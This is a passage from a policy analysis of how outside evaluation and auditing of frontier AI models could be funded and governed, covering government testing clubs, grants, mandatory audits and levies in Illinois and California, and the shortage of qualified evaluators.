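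Keeping findings within a group of countries would reduce free-riding but waste some of the findings' value. Suppose ten governments would each gain 4 from finding a flaw, and a unit of effort costs 1. If all ten search together, the best total effort is 3.69 units, so each pays 0.37 and has a net gain of 3.53. A government that leaves the group but can still read the results gains 3.89, because it pays nothing and the other nine will find the flaw almost as often. If the group shares results only with members, a government that leaves has to search alone and gains 1.61, so it would rather stay and pay.

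Such a club would keep its members contributing but shut out countries that can't afford to join. It could compromise by giving members the full results at once and publishing a summary later, so that members would still get something for their money and other countries would eventually learn about serious flaws.

The network's members divided the work of evaluation in three joint tests, but that is different from sharing confidential findings about an unreleased model. The announcement of the third test, in July 2025, named every member except the United States, where most of the leading developers are. This omission isn't evidence that the United States was free-riding, since its centre tests models directly under agreements with developers.

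China isn't a member either. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports no known outside tests of Chinese systems before their release. More money wouldn't necessarily lead to such testing, because Chinese law restricts what data can leave the country, and the American government can block deals that would give certain countries access to AI technology. A foreign evaluator can test a released Chinese model but would struggle to read a developer's internal records.

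Government institutes probably increase the amount of evaluation, since most of their money comes from taxpayers who would never have donated. Their effect on quality is harder to judge. An institute doesn't depend on developers' fees, but it may depend on developers voluntarily giving it access to their models, and its government may want domestic AI companies to succeed. Publishing its methods and sharing some tests with foreign institutes would make leniency easier to detect. No study has compared the accuracy of government and private evaluations of AI.

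### Grants

Grants already pay for a large part of outside evaluation. In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie called philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient. The $71 million committed to METR the next year casts doubt on "insufficient" for the best-known evaluator, but it came after a prominent incident, which suggests that donors respond to news. Evaluators who hire people for several years need funding that continues after news coverage ends.

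How a funder pays may matter as much as the amount. In the effort model, a subsidy for every hour of work adds more searching than a grant for a fixed amount. Grants can also lower the fixed cost of starting. If a secure office costs $3 million a year and three evaluators each need one for four months, a funder could provide one shared office instead of three and save $6 million. This wouldn't give anyone less reason to evaluate, because an office doesn't answer a question that another evaluator was planning to study.

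Grants don't remove the pressure over access or the influence of donors. A funder could reduce its own influence by promising several years' money in advance, whatever the evaluator finds, and by paying for searches whether or not they find a flaw. The evidence for these measures is indirect, because researchers haven't compared the findings of AI evaluators funded by grants with those of evaluators funded by fees.

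### The case against mandatory audits and levies

Mandatory audits take a larger share of revenue from small developers than from large ones. If a thorough audit costs $10 million, it takes 2 percent of revenue from a developer just past the $500 million threshold in Illinois and 0.05 percent from one with revenue of $20 billion. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that startups that can't afford even a basic audit might not launch their products. The Illinois threshold exempts them, but it also exempts a small developer with a dangerous system. A levy proportional to revenue or spending avoids this problem, which is a reason not to base what a developer pays on how much evaluation it needs.

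Audit rules can also benefit the groups that propose them. Fathom, the nonprofit whose head Andrew Freedman warned about rubber-stamping, sponsored the 2025 draft of SB 813. The California Senate Judiciary Committee said Fathom hoped to become one of the private bodies that would certify AI systems under the bill. The draft would have protected developers from claims for injury and property damage caused by certified systems. The California Chamber of Commerce and Consumer Attorneys of California both opposed it.

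Legal protection would have made a certificate very valuable, giving developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The final law makes an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence in court, so a developer gains less from a favourable report. Fathom's involvement is a good reason for legislators to check who would earn money from each rule, but it doesn't show bad faith, since an organisation that believes in certification might well want to provide it.

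Another objection is that compulsory audits will become a formality. When AB 1405 was before a legislative committee, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called it "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging auditors. She warned that a register without clear standards would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust, according to Citizen Portal. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits to the financial audits that businesses rely on.

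Gujarat's compulsory audits give Bennett's argument some support, but they became more accurate without any new scientific standards. AI is harder to audit because evaluators often disagree about what to measure. The final version of AB 1405 requires auditors to follow recognised standards only where appropriate ones exist, so at first much will depend on the auditor's judgement.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a nonprofit, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies, that would inspect AI auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. It also warns that low thresholds for compulsory audits may encourage auditors to "churn out" poor ones. The nonprofit could catch some of these, but it would need some of the same scarce experts as the auditors.

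The shortage of evaluators may be the strongest objection to moving quickly. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, or two person-years of work. If 15 developers each needed an audit of that size every year, the audits would occupy 30 of the field's roughly 300 people. If each developer needed a team of 20 all year, nobody would be left to write benchmarks or investigate incidents. *Frontier AI Auditing* expects that evaluators could probably provide its lower levels of assurance to most developers, but couldn't yet provide the highest level to all of them.

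The shortage would also limit what a levy could buy. Suppose a levy adds $150 million to the $120 million the field now spends, but evaluators can increase their staff by only a fifth in the first year, from 300 to 360. If they spend the whole $270 million on staff, the average cost per person rises from $400,000 to $750,000, and more than four fifths of the new money goes on higher pay instead of more people. Higher pay would gradually attract researchers from developers, which is part of the levy's purpose, but a fund could get more for its money by starting small, paying for training, and raising the levy as the number of evaluators grows.
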